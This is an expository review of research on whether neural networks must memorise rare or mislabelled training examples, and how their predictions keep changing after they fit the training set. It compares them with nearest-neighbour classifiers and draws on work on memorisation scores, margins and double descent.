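Neural networks usually fit nearly all their training examples. According to the standard theory of learning, a well-tuned learner should not fit outliers and mislabelled examples, because memorising them does not improve accuracy on new inputs. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) explains this by arguing that many kinds of example are so rare that the training set contains only one of each, and that a learner must memorise these to reach the lowest possible error.

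A class such as "bird" contains many kinds of picture, because photographs show different species from different angles and against different backgrounds. A few kinds are common and many are rare, a pattern called a long tail. Suppose a kind occurs once in the training set and nothing else there reveals its label. The learner can either memorise the label or guess on every new input of that kind. Memorising helps if the kind is fairly common and happened to appear only once, but the learner cannot tell from a single example whether this is so or whether the kind will hardly ever appear again, which would make memorising useless.

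A simplified version of one of Feldman's examples has two classes and 1,000 training examples. Half of all inputs come from 500 common kinds, each making up one in a thousand inputs. The other half come from 500,000 rare kinds, each making up one in a million. About 184 of the common kinds and 500 of the rare ones will occur exactly once in the training set. Memorising an example of a common kind gives the right answer on 0.1% of new inputs, while memorising one of a rare kind does so on only 0.0001%.

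If the learner memorises all 684 single examples, it correctly classifies the 184 common kinds, which make up 18.4% of new inputs. If it memorises none of them and guesses, it gets half of those inputs wrong, which raises its error by about nine percentage points. The 500 examples of rare kinds barely improve its accuracy, but the learner has to memorise them too because it cannot distinguish them from the useful ones.

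Feldman's general theorem states that a learner's expected error is at least

lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples that it gets wrong),

with τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹],

where n is the number of training examples and α is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind. τ₁ is the frequency one should expect of a kind that has turned up exactly once, about 0.027% in the example above. The lowest achievable error is that of the best learner with the same amount of data. It differs from R\*, which is zero here because the labels contain no noise.

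Feldman also works out a more realistic case in which frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the most common kind is twice as frequent as the second, three times as frequent as the third, and so on. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind. If there are ten equally common classes, the lowest achievable error is about 15%, and a learner that does not fit these single examples has an error about seven percentage points higher. The argument also applies when some labels are wrong, provided that the label in the training set is still the most likely one.

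In these calculations, a new input can be identical to a stored one. Photographs almost never repeat exactly, so Feldman must assume that memorising one example also changes the predictions for others of its kind. 1-NN meets this condition if every member of a kind is closer to the other members than to anything else, since one stored example then labels the whole kind. Feldman proves a similar result for linear classifiers with a large margin in very high dimensions. No such proof exists for deep networks, and the argument relies partly on Cohen and colleagues' finding that networks agree with k-NN and with linear rules on the last representation. It therefore assumes some of the resemblance to nearest neighbours that one might want it to explain.

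### A score for each training example

Feldman turns the strict sense of memorisation into a number. The memorisation score of example i is

Pr[xᵢ classified correctly after training with example i] − Pr[xᵢ classified correctly after training without it],

where the probabilities reflect the randomness of training, such as the random starting weights. If a network is right about a photograph in 95% of training runs that include it and in 20% of runs that do not, the photograph's score is 0.75.

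1-NN is deterministic and fits its training set, so an example's score is 1 if its nearest neighbour has a different label and 0 if the labels match.

Feldman proves that, averaged over possible training sets, the mean memorisation score equals training accuracy minus accuracy on new inputs. 1-NN with the L1 pixel distance correctly classifies 38.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images and practically all of its training images, so it must have memorised about 61% of the training images. For the network CoSwin, which has a test accuracy of 96.6%, the mean score can hardly exceed 0.034. By this measure, the nearest-neighbour classifier memorises far more of CIFAR-10 than the network.

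### Which photographs networks memorise

Computing the scores directly would mean leaving out one photograph at a time and retraining repeatedly, which takes millions of runs for a set of 50,000. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated them with only thousands of runs. They trained 4,000 networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet, using a random 70% of the data for each network. For every photograph, they compared the networks trained on it with the networks trained without it. They also used these networks to estimate how much each training photograph affected the chance of classifying a given test photograph correctly.

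About 32% of the ImageNet training photographs had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Photographs with scores near zero were typical of their class, while those with scores near one were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled. When Feldman and Zhang removed the photographs scoring 0.3 or more and retrained, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points. Removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6 points. The memorised photographs contributed more to test accuracy than random ones, even though they included the mislabelled ones.

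They then looked for pairs in which a test photograph depended on a memorised training photograph of the same class. The training photograph had to have a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence on the test photograph of at least 0.15.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in these pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
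| Test images that depend on a single training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Most of the affected test images depended on just one training image, as the long-tail argument predicts. MNIST has few such pairs because handwritten digits vary less and each class has thousands of examples.

Where influence was above 0.4, the paired images were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. More than 80% of the pairs had a lower influence, and most of these were very similar images that were not from the same series.

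On CIFAR-100, removing the training images in these pairs, at most about 2% of the training set, lowered test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly the whole loss. On this rare part of the data, networks resemble 1-NN, where removing a stored example changes predictions only for the inputs closest to it.

The networks only partly resemble nearest-neighbour classifiers. When trained without the paired training images, they still classified 45% of the corresponding test images correctly, compared with 1% for guessing among 100 classes, so other training images must have helped. Feldman and Zhang also judged similarity by eye, which does not establish that the influential image was the nearest neighbour under any particular distance. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*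 (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help with new combinations of what they contain. Such a combination need not look much like any single stored example.

Feldman and Zhang also trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, froze its last representation, and repeated the subset procedure, training only a new linear layer on top. Only 38 training images scored 0.25 or more, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The frozen network had already been trained on every image and had placed the unusual ones close to others of their class, so a linear layer could classify them without having been trained on them. A k-NN search on the same representation would probably miss most of the memorisation for the same reason.

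### Near-duplicates in the CIFAR test sets

Part of the benefit of memorisation comes from how people assemble image collections. In *Do We Train on Test Data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) searched CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for test images with duplicates or near-duplicates in the training set. They trained a small convolutional network, used its representation to find each test image's nearest training image, and inspected the closest pairs by hand. They counted identical images, differently processed versions of one photograph, and different photographs distinguishable only at a second glance.

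In CIFAR-10, 286 of the 10,000 test images had such a duplicate in the training set, and in CIFAR-100, 891 did. Including duplicates within the test sets, the proportions were 3.3% and 10%. A ResNet-110 made no mistakes on the CIFAR-10 test images with training duplicates, compared with an error rate of 5.3% on the full test set. For CIFAR-100, the error rates were 2.9% on the images with training duplicates and 26.1% on the full test set.

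Barz and Denzler then replaced the duplicates in the test sets with new images from the collection that CIFAR came from, and retested six networks. The ranking of the networks hardly changed, and the error rate rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. Near-duplicates therefore explain very little of the accuracy on CIFAR-10. Even on the cleaned test set, the ResNet-110 classified 94.2% of the images correctly, far more than 1-NN on pixels does on the original test set.

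These increases may exaggerate the effect of duplicates. The ResNet-110 made about 51 more mistakes on CIFAR-10 after Barz and Denzler replaced at most 325 images, which means it got at least 15% of the new images wrong. Its error rate on the original images was about a third of that, so the replacements were probably harder than average. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) found that removing near-duplicates from its test sets barely changed the results of networks trained on much larger collections.

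Some of the strongest pairs of training and test images that Feldman and Zhang found in CIFAR-100 are near-duplicates, so they do not show that rare kinds of object require memorisation. The weaker pairs, in which the images are similar but come from different series of photographs, are better evidence for that claim.

### Is memorisation necessary or merely common?

Feldman's theorem makes memorisation necessary only under certain conditions, one of which concerns how frequent the different kinds of example are. In the case with 1,000 training examples, the benefit came entirely from kinds with a frequency of about one in a thousand. Feldman also proves that memorising single examples gains almost nothing if every kind is much more common or much rarer than that. The frequency condition is hard to check on real photographs because nobody has a definitive list of kinds. Feldman notes that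 the kinds depend on the learner's representation and need not match human categories.

The labels must also be hard to predict from the rest of the data. A learner that has never seen a penguin may need to memorise one, but a learner with better features, or with experience of other pictures, might recognise it as a bird anyway, and the memorisation score would then be low. Whether an example requires memorisation therefore depends on the example, the training set and the learner.

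Fitting the training set is not strictly necessary either. Feldman points out that one could alter any classifier to give wrong answers on exactly its training photographs, with practically no change in its accuracy on new ones. A memorised example matters because of its effect on similar inputs.

Arpit and colleagues had earlier concluded that networks do not need to memorise, because in their experiments some forms of regularisation made networks worse at fitting random labels without much reducing their accuracy on real ones. Feldman replies that nearly all these networks still reached almost perfect training accuracy on the real labels, while their test accuracy was at most 78%. A gap of more than 20 points implies a mean memorisation score above 0.2, so these networks had memorised a good deal. The reply is convincing, because a network that cannot memorise everything can still memorise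 many examples.

Privacy-protecting methods provide a more direct test, because they limit how much any single training example can affect the result. In a study that Feldman cites, such a method reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for the same models without the restriction. The lower accuracy fits the theory, but such methods also add noise, which could lower accuracy for other reasons.

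Feldman and Zhang's removal experiments do not settle whether memorisation is necessary. They compared networks trained with and without an unusual photograph, whereas the theory concerns a learner that has the photograph but does not memorise it. Such a learner might still learn something useful from it. Most memorised photographs also had no measurable benefit. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 had a memorisation score of at least 0.25, but at most 1,015 clearly helped with a test image. The theory allows for this, which makes it harder to refute. It predicts that learners must store many useless examples along with the useful ones, and a test set of 10,000 images will contain no examples of many rare kinds.

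Other theoretical work concerns memorising an example's content as well as its label. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization* (2025) describes an earlier theorem about clusters of d-bit strings, where the learner sees a single example from a cluster. The learner can recognise other members from that example, but only if it retains an amount of information about it that grows in proportion to d, most of which is irrelevant to the classification. 1-NN keeps the whole string, which is wasteful in general but only slightly so here.

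Memorising exceptions can also do harm by allowing a network to keep a bad rule. Suppose that nearly all cows in a training set stand on grass and a few stand on a beach. A network could learn that grass means "cow" and memorise each beach photograph. Its training loss would then be close to zero, so gradient descent would do little to replace the rule, and the network would fail to recognise new cows that aren't on grass.

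### Correcting a network with its nearest neighbours

If rules and stored exceptions complement each other, one can build them as separate parts. In *ResMem*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2023) first train a network in the usual way and then record its residual on each training example, which is the correct answer (1 for the right class and 0 for the others) minus the network's probabilities. For a new input, they find the closest training examples in the network's representation, average their residuals, weighting closer examples more heavily, and add the result to the network's output.

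Suppose the network gives a photograph of a rose a probability of 0.55 for "poppy" and 0.45 for "rose". The photograph's nearest neighbours include several training photographs of roses that the network also misclassified as poppies, and the neighbours' average residual is +0.2 for "rose" and −0.2 for "poppy". Adding these residuals to the network's probabilities gives 0.65 for "rose" and 0.35 for "poppy", so the corrected answer is right.

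On CIFAR-100, the correction raised the test accuracy of ResNet-8, a very small convolutional network, from 56.5% to 59.7%. It fixed wrong predictions on 5.9% of the test images and made correct predictions wrong on 2.7%. The same method raised the word-prediction accuracy of T5-small, a small language model, from 38.0% to 40.9%, slightly above the 40.1% of the next larger model. For the much larger T5-large, the gain was only 0.8 percentage points.

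Where the correction helped, the network's original answer had often been nearly right, such as "poppy" for a rose, "rabbit" for a squirrel or "pine tree" for a palm tree. Yang and colleagues suggest that the network learns coarse distinctions and that the neighbours supply the finer ones. The correction also helped more when the network had learned less. When they stopped training halfway, after 128 epochs, the correction raised accuracy from 34.0% to 49.3%.

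ResMem shows that dividing the work this way is useful, but not that ordinary networks do it. The method needs a network too small, or a dataset too large, for the network to fit every example, because, as Yang and colleagues note, a network that fits its training set perfectly leaves no residuals to correct. Such a network may already have stored its exceptions internally, without a separate list of neighbours.

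### Storing examples or features in a very small network

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic examined how the same parameters can store either individual examples or general features. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained a network to compress an input and then reconstruct it. Each input x has 10,000 entries, which stand for features that may be present or absent. Each feature is present with a probability of one in a thousand, so a typical input has about ten. The network first computes Wx, a list of just two numbers, and then tries to recover the input as

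x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where W and b are the parameters. Two numbers can't describe 10,000 features accurately, so the network can preserve only a little of the information. Because each input's representation is a point in the plane, one can see directly what the network has stored.

After training on a small dataset, the network placed the training examples at the corners of a regular polygon, while the features formed no clear pattern. After training on a large dataset, it arranged five of the features in a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. With an intermediate amount of data, the arrangement was messy, and the loss on new inputs was higher than with either less or more data.

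Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, repeated the experiment and found the same three regimes, though they began at different dataset sizes. He also varied how often each feature occurred. The networks changed to general features when the dataset contained each feature about ten times, whatever its frequency, and stronger weight decay did not move this point. The pattern was less clean in larger networks.

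Jermyn then repeated individual training examples. With two or three copies of an example, little changed. With more, the network could store both the example and the general features. In one run with 30,000 examples, the network stored four features and, in place of the fifth, an example that occurred five times. This is a very simple case of a rule and an exception sharing the same parameters and competing for space.

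However, the exception in this run was a repeated example, while Feldman's argument is about examples that occur only once. The network had just two numbers to work with, so it had almost no room for such examples. Henighan and colleagues call their account of memorisation naive and expect it to be too simple for real networks.

### Rules and facts in one kernel machine

Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, study a task that requires both generalisation and memorisation and is simple enough to solve mathematically. Each input is a list of d random numbers. With probability 1 − ε, its label follows a rule, the sign of w\*·x, where w\* is a fixed list of weights that the learner does not know. With probability ε, the label is set by a coin toss and represents a fact that no rule could predict.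 The learner is not told which labels are facts. It has to apply the rule to new inputs and recall the label of every fact in the training set.

The training data are the same as if some labels were wrong, but here the model is supposed to remember those labels. A linear classifier can't both learn the rule and recall the facts well. If it learns the rule perfectly, it gets half of the facts wrong. 1-NN recalls every fact, but in high dimensions it does hardly better than guessing on a new input, because even the closest training example is almost unrelated to that input.

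Kernel machines can do both. Let ρ = x·x′/d be the similarity of two inputs, which is close to 1 for an input and itself and close to 0 for two different random inputs. In the limit of many dimensions, only two properties of the kernel matter, so one can take it to be

K = aρ + bρ².

With 10,000 dimensions, two different inputs typically have a ρ of about 0.01. The term aρ is then about 0.01a, and over thousands of examples these contributions add up to a linear rule. The term bρ² is only about 0.0001b for two different inputs, but it is b for an input compared with itself, where ρ is 1. The machine can therefore use this second term to correct its answer on one training example while hardly affecting any other input.

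The balance between a and b determines whether the machine can do both tasks at once. Farné and colleagues prove that with squared loss and a penalty of strength λ on the weights, the machine learns the rule best when

λ + b = a(π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1).

If 10% of the labels are facts and a = 1, the right-hand side is 0.94. A kernel with b = 0.94 needs no penalty, so it learns the rule as well as any kernel of this type and still recalls every fact. If b is 0.2, the best penalty is 0.74, and the machine forgets some facts. If b is 2, the machine recalls every fact but learns the rule less well. With the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, no kernel reaches both optima exactly.

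A learner can recall every fact with little extra error on new inputs. With 10% facts and about 2.2 training examples per dimension, the balanced kernel gets 20.8% of new inputs wrong, while the best possible learner gets 20.1% wrong. Once the training set is large, though, quadrupling it roughly halves the kernel machine's error but divides the best learner's error by four. Farné and colleagues leave open whether a neural network could match the faster rate and still remember the facts.

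They also tested networks on photographs, with 6,144 training images from CIFAR-10. Cats and dogs had their correct labels, and 1,228 cars were labelled cat or dog at random. They froze each network's last representation and fitted a new linear output layer with different penalties. With an untrained two-layer network, the penalty that gave the best accuracy on new cats and dogs produced an output layer that no longer gave many of the cars their assigned labels. Training the two-layer network improved both accuracy on new cats and dogs and memorisation of the cars, though some conflict between the two remained. With a trained four-layer network, the output layer that was best on new cats and dogs still gave every car its assigned label.

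The four-layer network therefore learned a useful distinction and memorised more than a thousand arbitrary labels in one representation. Farné and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not establish that the extra layers were responsible. It was also a fairly easy test of keeping rules and exceptions apart, because all the exceptions were cars and looked nothing like cats or dogs. An irregular verb such as "go" has no comparable feature to distinguish it from regular verbs.

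## What keeps changing after the training set is fitted

Gradient descent can keep changing a network's answers on new inputs after the network has fitted its training set. This is the basis of a simple argument against the claim that networks are nearest-neighbour classifiers.

### The argument

1. If the distance does not change, 1-NN gives a held-out input the same label at all times once it has stored the training set.
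2. Networks change some of their labels for held-out inputs after they have fitted the training set.
3. These networks are therefore not 1-NN classifiers with a fixed distance.

The argument relies on changes that come after fitting, because a network that still gets some training examples wrong is trivially different from a 1-NN classifier, which gets all of them right. The argument applies to 1-NN with any fixed distance, while the accuracy figures for CIFAR-10 are evidence only against 1-NN with pixel distances.

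If a network first labels a photograph "cat" and later "dog", 1-NN can match it before or after the change, but not both. So if a network changes its label for 2% of held-out inputs, it must disagree with 1-NN on at least 1% of all held-out inputs at one of the two times. This does not show at which time, and the network could agree with 1-NN on all the other inputs.

### Two training points

A linear classifier with two weights is simple enough to follow by hand. It computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with no constant term, and labels a point positive if the score is above zero. The training set has one positive example at (1, 0) and one negative example at (0, −4).

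The weights start at zero and follow the gradient flow on the logistic loss, which is −log p for two classes. It charges each example log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the score for the positive example and minus the score for the negative one. The loss adds up these two charges, so

dw₁/dt = 1 / (1 + e^(w₁)) and dw₂/dt = 4 / (1 + e^(4w₂)).

The solutions satisfy w₁ + e^(w₁) = t + 1 and 4w₂ + e^(4w₂) = 16t + 1, where t is the training time (the step size times the number of steps). Both weights are positive as soon as training begins, so training accuracy is 100% from then on.

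The new point (1, −3) is 1.41 away from the negative example and 3 away from the positive one. 1-NN therefore always classifies it as negative, but the linear classifier's prediction changes as training continues.

| Time t | w₁ | w₂ | Score of (1, −3) | Answer | Training loss | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.67 | −1.55 | negative | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 1.84 | −0.96 | negative | 0.011 | 0.93 |
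| 1,000 | 6.90 | 2.42 | −0.36 | negative | 0.0011 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 3.00 | 0.22 | positive | 0.00011 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 4.15 | 1.37 | positive | 0.0000011 | 0.96 |

The change comes at about t = 4,120. With a step size of 0.1, that is more than 41,000 steps after the classifier fitted both examples. By then the training loss is only 0.00026.

The negative example is four times as far from the origin as the positive one, so at first it changes w₂ much faster than the positive example changes w₁. But the classifier soon gives the negative example a large negative score, which leaves little loss on it, so w₂ changes more slowly and w₁ catches up. The ratio w₂/w₁ starts at 4 and falls towards ¼, and the predicted class for (1, −3) changes when the ratio falls below ⅓.

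### Why the boundary keeps moving

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this happens for every training set that a linear classifier of this kind can fit. With the logistic loss and a small enough step size, the weights follow

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ gives the boundary with the largest margin. It is the shortest list of weights for which every training example has m ≥ 1. For almost every training set the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded, so ŵ log t eventually dominates. In the two-point example, ŵ is (1, ¼) and ρ approaches (0, 0.69). The score of (1, −3) is therefore about 0.25 log t − 2.08, which crosses zero at t = 4,096, close to the exact time.

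The logistic loss never reaches zero, so the weights grow without limit. Each example's contribution to the gradient shrinks roughly like e^(−m), where m is the example's margin, so eventually only the examples closest to the boundary contribute noticeably. These examples alone determine the boundary with the largest margin.

The training loss falls like 1/t, but the direction of the weights converges much more slowly, with an error that shrinks like 1/log t. Halving that error requires squaring the training time.

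The squared loss can reach zero at finite weights, where its gradient vanishes, so a model that fits its training values exactly stops changing unless something else, such as weight decay, moves its weights. For example, a linear model with weights (1, 3), trained on the single point (1, 0) with the value 1, fits that point exactly and predicts 4 at (1, 1). A little weight decay shrinks the second weight towards zero while hardly moving the first, so the prediction at (1, 1) falls to about 1. This is also the 1-NN prediction, so a late change can bring a model closer to 1-NN.

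For deep networks, Soudry and colleagues' proof covers only special cases, such as training a single layer after the ReLU units have stopped switching on and off. The choice of optimiser also matters. Adam fitted a stretched version of a small dataset but had not reached the largest-margin boundary after two million epochs. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, describes later work in which Lyu and Li extended the theory to a class of deep networks. Lyu and Li also measured margins, scaled for weight size, in fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR, and found that the margins kept growing after the networks had fitted the training set.

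Boosting is an earlier case of the same effect. A boosted classifier is a weighted vote of many simple rules, added one at a time with more emphasis on the training examples that the current vote handles badly. In the 1990s, researchers noticed that its error on new data could keep falling after its training error had reached zero. Schapire and colleagues explained this in 1998 through margins. An example's margin is the share of the weight that votes for its correct label minus the share that votes against it, so a split of 60% to 40% gives a margin of 0.2. Adding more rules can raise that margin to 0.5 without changing the predicted label of any training example, while the predicted labels of new inputs with close votes may change.

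Soudry and colleagues point out that AdaBoost, the best-known boosting method, reduces an exponential loss by changing one weight at a time. With small enough steps, it also converges to a largest-margin solution, but the margin is measured using the L1 norm of the weights.

### A network trained for 4,000 epochs

Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without weight decay or early stopping.

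| Epoch | Training error | Training loss | Validation error | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 0.1 | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 100 | 1.2% | 0.03 | 10.4% | 0.55 |
| 200 | 0.6% | 0.02 | 11.1% | 0.77 |
| 400 | 0.07% | 0.002 | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 2,000 | 0% | 0.0001 | 8.92% | 1.01 |
| 4,000 | 0% | 0.00003 | 8.9% | 1.18 |

Between epochs 2,000 and 4,000, with training accuracy already at 100%, the training loss fell by another two-thirds. The validation error fell by only 0.02 percentage points, or two images in 10,000. Nearly all of the improvement in validation error came earlier, while the network was still getting some training images wrong.

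This is weak support for the premise that labels change after fitting, but many labels can change with little effect on the error rate. If the network corrected its labels for 100 images and mislabelled 98 that it had previously got right, the error would also fall by two images in 10,000. A change from one wrong label to another would not affect the error. A proper test of the premise would count the changed labels, which these figures do not include.

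### Validation loss can rise while accuracy holds

The validation loss in this run more than doubled while the error fell. Soudry and colleagues explain that this can happen if the largest-margin classifier gets even one validation example wrong. As the weights grow, the network's wrong prediction becomes more confident, and the validation loss eventually grows like log t.

Suppose that the validation set for the two-point classifier consists of (1, −3) and (1, −5), and that the correct label of both is positive. At t = 100, the classifier gets both wrong, with an average loss of 2.97. At t = 1,000,000, it gets the first one right, but the average loss has risen to 3.57 because the loss on (1, −5) has gone from 4.66 to 6.92. If (1, −5) were the only validation example, the loss would rise by almost half while the predicted label stayed the same. Since 1-NN predicts only a label, a change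 in confidence alone does not distinguish a network from 1-NN.

Venter, Theunissen and Davel (2021), in *Pre-interpolation Loss Behaviour in Neural Networks*, looked at which images cause the rise in validation loss. They trained 95 networks, with hidden layers of 7 to 2,000 units, on 5,000 MNIST digits until each had fitted the training set. They compared each network at that point with the same network when its validation loss was lowest. From the point of lowest loss to the point of fitting, loss rose and accuracy fell in the narrowest networks, while in the larger ones both often rose.

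The comparison of the 95 networks ends when they fit the training set, so it does not show what happens afterwards. Venter and colleagues followed four other networks for 150 epochs and examined the loss on each validation image. As training went on, the loss fell for the vast majority of images and rose steeply for a small minority. The images with extreme losses at the end had usually been outliers for most of training. This counts against the common explanation that the average loss rises because many correct answers become borderline.

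It is less clear that growing weights explain the rise in ordinary training. In *Stability vs Implicit Bias of Gradient Methods on Separable Data and Beyond*, Schliserman and Koren (2022) studied linear classifiers on data that some linear rule separates with margin γ, including all new data. They proved that after T steps on n training examples, the logistic loss on new data is at most of the order of

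log²T / (γ²T) + log²T / (γ²n).

This remains small unless T is exponentially large, so in their setting the rise affects only the very late stages of training. In the CIFAR-10 run, the loss was already rising by epoch 100. But the network still misclassified about a tenth of the validation images, so the assumption that one rule separates all new data probably does not hold there. Schliserman and Koren also find that for some other losses, stopping early gives a better guarantee than training to the limit, so late changes can make a classifier worse.

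Loss and performance also diverge when developers fine-tune language models (continue training them on a smaller set of examples). *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports experiments with two 8-billion-parameter models on four tasks, with 5,000 examples each. Validation loss was lowest after about two epochs and then rose until the eighth, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. Over the same period, an automatic judge's scores for the models' answers held steady or improved. Stopping at the lowest validation loss would have ended training too early.

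Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested what happens once a model predicts almost every word of its fine-tuning examples. Olmo3-7B had reached that point by 32 epochs, when its average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks was 38.8%. After 128 epochs, its accuracy was 38.4%. The accuracy of the smaller Qwen3-4B fell from 22.9% to 12.4% between 32 and 128 epochs. These figures come from separate training runs with the same number of updates, so the 128-epoch runs used only a quarter as many examples. The fall may be due to the smaller training set rather than the extra epochs.

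### Double descent over training time

Networks trained with wrong labels show much larger late changes. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet18 networks of different widths for up to 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the training labels replaced by random wrong ones. In the wide networks, test error fell, rose as the network came close to fitting the training set, and then fell again, a pattern called double descent over training time. In networks of medium width, which could only just fit the training set, test error fell and then rose, so it was better to stop training early. In the smallest networks, test error kept falling.

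Nakkiran and colleagues explain this through effective model complexity, the size of the largest training set that a given training procedure can fit almost perfectly. Longer training raises this complexity, and test error peaks when it roughly equals the number of training examples. Their intuition is that a model that can only just fit its data has essentially one way to do so, and that forcing it to fit wrong labels as well spoils its predictions elsewhere. A model with more capacity can fit the same labels in many ways. *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"*, a forum post, suggests that the second fall in error comes from gradient descent's tendency to find simple solutions, which can take effect only when there are several solutions.

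Double descent over training time depends heavily on label noise. Nakkiran and colleagues report that it appeared in none of their settings without added wrong labels, though some of those settings had double descent over model size. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) finds that without label noise, test error fell steadily at every network width, and that there seems to be a critical noise level below which the second descent does not occur. With 10% wrong labels, its wider networks had a strong second descent, but the first minimum in test error was lower than the second, so stopping early was still better. In other cases, training to the end worked better than stopping early.

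Nakkiran and colleagues regard wrong labels as only one way of making the data hard for the model to represent, but the largest late changes come from datasets that researchers have deliberately corrupted. Many of these effects disappear under optimal early stopping, partly because a network that stops training early may never fit its training set. Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that one should not expect double descent at all with suitable regularisation. But they cite work in which networks became more robust to adversarial examples, or better on unfamiliar kinds of data, after validation accuracy had levelled off. If so, a network still changes some of the labels it predicts while the validation curve is flat.

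Augmentation is a further problem because it changes the training set during training, so a 1-NN classifier that stored every altered copy as it arrived would change too. But Nakkiran and colleagues only mirrored their pictures and shifted them by up to four pixels in each direction, so each picture has at most 162 versions. After 1,000 epochs, a network has seen about 99.8% of them, and the classifier would hardly change any more. Double descent also occurred in their convolutional networks without augmentation, so altered copies can't be the whole explanation.

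Nakkiran and colleagues count a training set as fitted once the error on it is 10% or less, so some of the second descent could happen while the network is still learning its last training labels. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) found an overlap of this kind in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*. They trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels, the largest for 100,000 epochs and the others for a million. For the first 100 epochs, the largest network learned only the correct labels. It then learned the wrong ones too, and its test loss rose until about epoch 7,000. The test loss began to fall again before the network had reached its closest fit to the training data.

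By the end of training, all three networks had fitted the correct and wrong labels about equally well, but only the largest had a second descent. Fitting the training set is therefore not enough to produce one.

The second descent also appears in a network's sensitivity to small changes in its input. In experiments on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reports that this sensitivity rose and fell with the test error during training, provided that the networks were wide enough to fit the training set. The later fall in sensitivity is another difference from 1-NN with a fixed distance, which keeps the same boundaries throughout.

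### Linear models change too

These late changes can happen without a network learning better features. The two-point classifier has no hidden layers and so no features to learn. After it fits the training set, only the relative size of its two weights changes.

Double descent over training time doesn't require learned features. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) attributes it to parts of a model that learn at different speeds, each with its own best time to stop. The paper reports the effect both in overparameterised models and in models with too few parameters to fit the data.

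Suppose that a linear model predicts a number from two features. Gradient descent fits the first coefficient 100 times faster than the second, and noise in the training data distorts only the first. Let the expected squared errors due to the two coefficients be

q² + 0.5(1 − q)², with q = e^(−t), and e^(−0.02t).

The total starts at 2 and falls to 1.31 at t = 1.2. It then rises to 1.41 at t = 4, because the first coefficient is now fitting noise while the second has barely moved. As the second coefficient catches up, the total falls to 0.5.

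More recent work suggests that such changes can matter on real data. In *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization*, Muscarnera, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2026) train a model without weight decay until it fits the training set, then switch to weight decay with a form of momentum designed to shrink the weights quickly. On a small leukaemia dataset with many measurements per patient, logistic regression reached a test accuracy of 80.3% with this method and 57.2% with Adam. Both models were linear, so the improvement cannot come from a learned representation.

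However, the comparison is between training methods, so it does not show how much one model improved after fitting. Muscarnera and colleagues also limit their claims to small datasets. On two small language models, the switch reduced validation loss only slightly, and smaller weights were not reliably associated with lower loss.

A change in the weights does not by itself show that a network's predictions have changed. Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026), in *Flat oceans*, trained fully connected networks on MNIST and looked for weight changes that leave the outputs on 10,000 training images the same. Once a network had fitted the training set completely or almost completely, 16% to 64% of the independent directions of change within its second and third hidden layers left these outputs the same, as long as no ReLU unit switched on or off. The weights can therefore move a long way without visibly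 affecting the training curve. The calculation does not cover other images, so the outputs for those may or may not change.

### One training example

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on a single mathematics problem by rewarding it for correct answers. That problem was therefore the nearest neighbour of every input. Accuracy on it levelled off near 100% before step 100, but average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks then rose by another 3.4 percentage points by step 1,540. With a different training problem, the benchmark average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

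A 1-NN classifier with one stored example gives that example's answer to every question, whatever distance measure it uses, learned or not. If the example were the first problem, about the wind pressure on a sail, the classifier would always answer 12.8. The improved model clearly did not work like this. But it had already learned from a vast amount of text before the experiment, so the result rules out only a nearest-neighbour search over the new training set.

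The source of the late improvement is also uncertain. The training method included a term that rewards varied outputs, and this term alone, with no reward for correct answers, raised accuracy on one benchmark by 27.4 points. Wang and colleagues found that for some training problems, much of the overall gain may come from teaching the model to put its answers in the expected format. When they trained on 1,209 problems instead of one, they saw no late improvement, because test performance began to drop before training accuracy levelled off.

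### A learned distance would change as well
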